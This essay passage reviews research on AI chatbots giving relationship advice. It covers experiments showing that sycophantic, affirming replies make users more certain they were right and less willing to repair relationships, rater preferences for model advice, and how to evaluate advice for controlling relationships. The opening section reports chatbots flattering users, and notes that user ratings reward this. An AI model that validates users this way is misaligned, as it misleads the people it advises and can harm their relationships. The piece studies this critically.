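*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on whether validation influences those who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from r/AmItheAsshole and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticized their actions.

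| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, first experiment | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, second experiment | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The table compares people who received affirming replies with those who received critical ones. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Yet participants rated the affirming replies as better advice and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them, so training on users' ratings could easily make the problem worse.

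These results suggest that a cautious reply that never mentions breaking up can still make a break-up more likely, by convincing the user that the quarrel was entirely the partner's fault. But the experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. They also measured what people intended to do just after reading the advice, not whether they later apologized or stayed together.

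### Raters prefer the models' advice

People tend to prefer models' advice to forum advice when they don't know which is which. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit about self-discipline. For each post, raters compared two highly upvoted comments with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters included teachers, human resources staff, coaches and counselors. They ranked both models' replies above the top comment, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy.

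Length may account for some of this preference. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues had a language model improve the top comments. The average comment grew from 113 words to 317, and raters ranked these comments best overall, ahead of the improved GPT-4o replies. When the model made only the changes earlier raters had asked for, the comments stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. Raters may find longer replies more thorough, but r/relationship_advice voters who like "This is textbook abuse. Leave." want something other than thoroughness.

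Models have also done well against professional advice columnists. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Howe and colleagues in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 letters from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' own. The participants found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, empathetic and helpful, although most would still rather discuss their own problems with a person.

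Neither study is much help in judging advice about controlling husbands. Kumar and colleagues removed posts about crises and self-harm. A gentle, well-organized reply is probably ideal for someone who can't get up in the morning, but it could be dangerous for someone who is afraid to go home. The raters also judged only how good the advice seemed, and nobody followed up on whether it worked.

### A correction or a new error?

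The models' caution could be a useful correction. Forum posters probably have more serious problems than people who ask a chatbot, so advice that suits posters would be too drastic for most chatbot users. Commenters also hear only one side of the story, can't check whether the poster has money or somewhere to go, and rarely learn what happened afterwards. If so, post-training has removed some of the skew introduced by forum data.

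But the models' caution could also be a skew. Their leave ratio stayed well below the commenters' even on posts that all four models had labeled as harmful. People on the forum have read thousands of stories about isolation and surveillance, and some of them recognize a dangerous pattern early. A user in a dangerous relationship may already have heard from friends and relatives that her husband means well. Van Nuenen found that models were far more likely than commenters to urge posters to consider their partner's side, 10 times as likely for GPT-4.1-nano and 32 times for Ministral. That is bad advice for someone whose partner already controls how she sees things, though it is good advice in an ordinary quarrel.

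Both views can be right, because they apply to different users. In the earlier invented example, 11% of the people who ask a chatbot about a dispute have a controlling partner. Telling all of them to leave would be wrong for 89%, and telling all of them to talk would be wrong for 11%. Which policy is worse depends on how bad each mistake is. If failing to warn someone with a controlling partner is k times as bad as wrongly telling someone to leave, the chatbot should recommend leaving whenever the chance that the partner is controlling is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 8 it is 11%. Two advisers who assume the same base rate can therefore give opposite advice because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

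Compared with the models, the commenters may assume that control is more common, or they may consider it worse to miss a case. A leave ratio can't distinguish between these explanations. The models' frequent use of terms like "red flag" suggests that their norms explain at least part of the difference, but nobody has asked the models to estimate how likely control is in each post.

An adviser also has more than two options. Asking whether she feels safe, or giving her the number of a domestic violence hotline, has little downside if the husband is harmless and could matter a great deal if he isn't. Van Nuenen's ratio would not count such a reply if it contained none of the listed words. A model could therefore give excellent advice to someone in danger without getting any closer to the forum's score.

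### What to compare advice with

The forum can't serve as the standard of good advice, because its top comments show what voters liked, based on one person's account. A model that matched those comments perfectly would have learned the users' habits along with their experience. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, although their results held up when they used judgments from paid crowdworkers instead.

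Practitioners would be a better standard for situations that involve danger. Couples therapists and people who work with victims of abuse know more than forum voters about what tends to happen next, and can say what they would ask before recommending anything. But they also see an unrepresentative group of people. Couples in counseling rarely raise abuse, while nearly everyone who contacts a shelter does. A panel should include both professions and report where they disagree.

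Researchers can also check whether a reply covers what the user needs to decide, without assuming which decision is right. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) does this for a parent of two who has fought with their partner every day for six months and asks whether to try therapy or separate. A good reply has to compare the two options and discuss whether there is abuse or contempt, whether both partners are willing to go to therapy, and how each choice would affect the children. "Only you can decide" counts as a failure. This standard would penalize both a vague chatbot reply and a forum comment that says only "Leave him."

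For questions about norms, such as whether secretly searching a spouse's phone justifies ending the marriage, a representative panel would show what the public thinks and how much people disagree. It would correct for the forum's young membership and the influence of its most active members. It couldn't show which advice leads to better lives, since most panelists would never have been in the situation.

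Only outcomes can show that, so researchers could ask people some months later whether they are safe, how they are doing and whether they regret what they did. Whether the couple is still together would be a poor measure, because separating can be a good outcome. Randomly assigning people in danger to advice that might harm them would be wrong, so experiments would have to be limited to less serious conflicts.

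For serious cases, researchers could start with people who have asked for advice in the past and are now safe. With their consent, an interviewer would find out what was happening when they wrote their original message. Models and practitioners would then answer that message without seeing the interview. The researchers could count how often each missed a controlling partner and how often each recommended leaving over an ordinary quarrel. They should report the two error rates separately. Most quarrels are ordinary, so a chatbot that never recommends leaving could look accurate on a single combined score.
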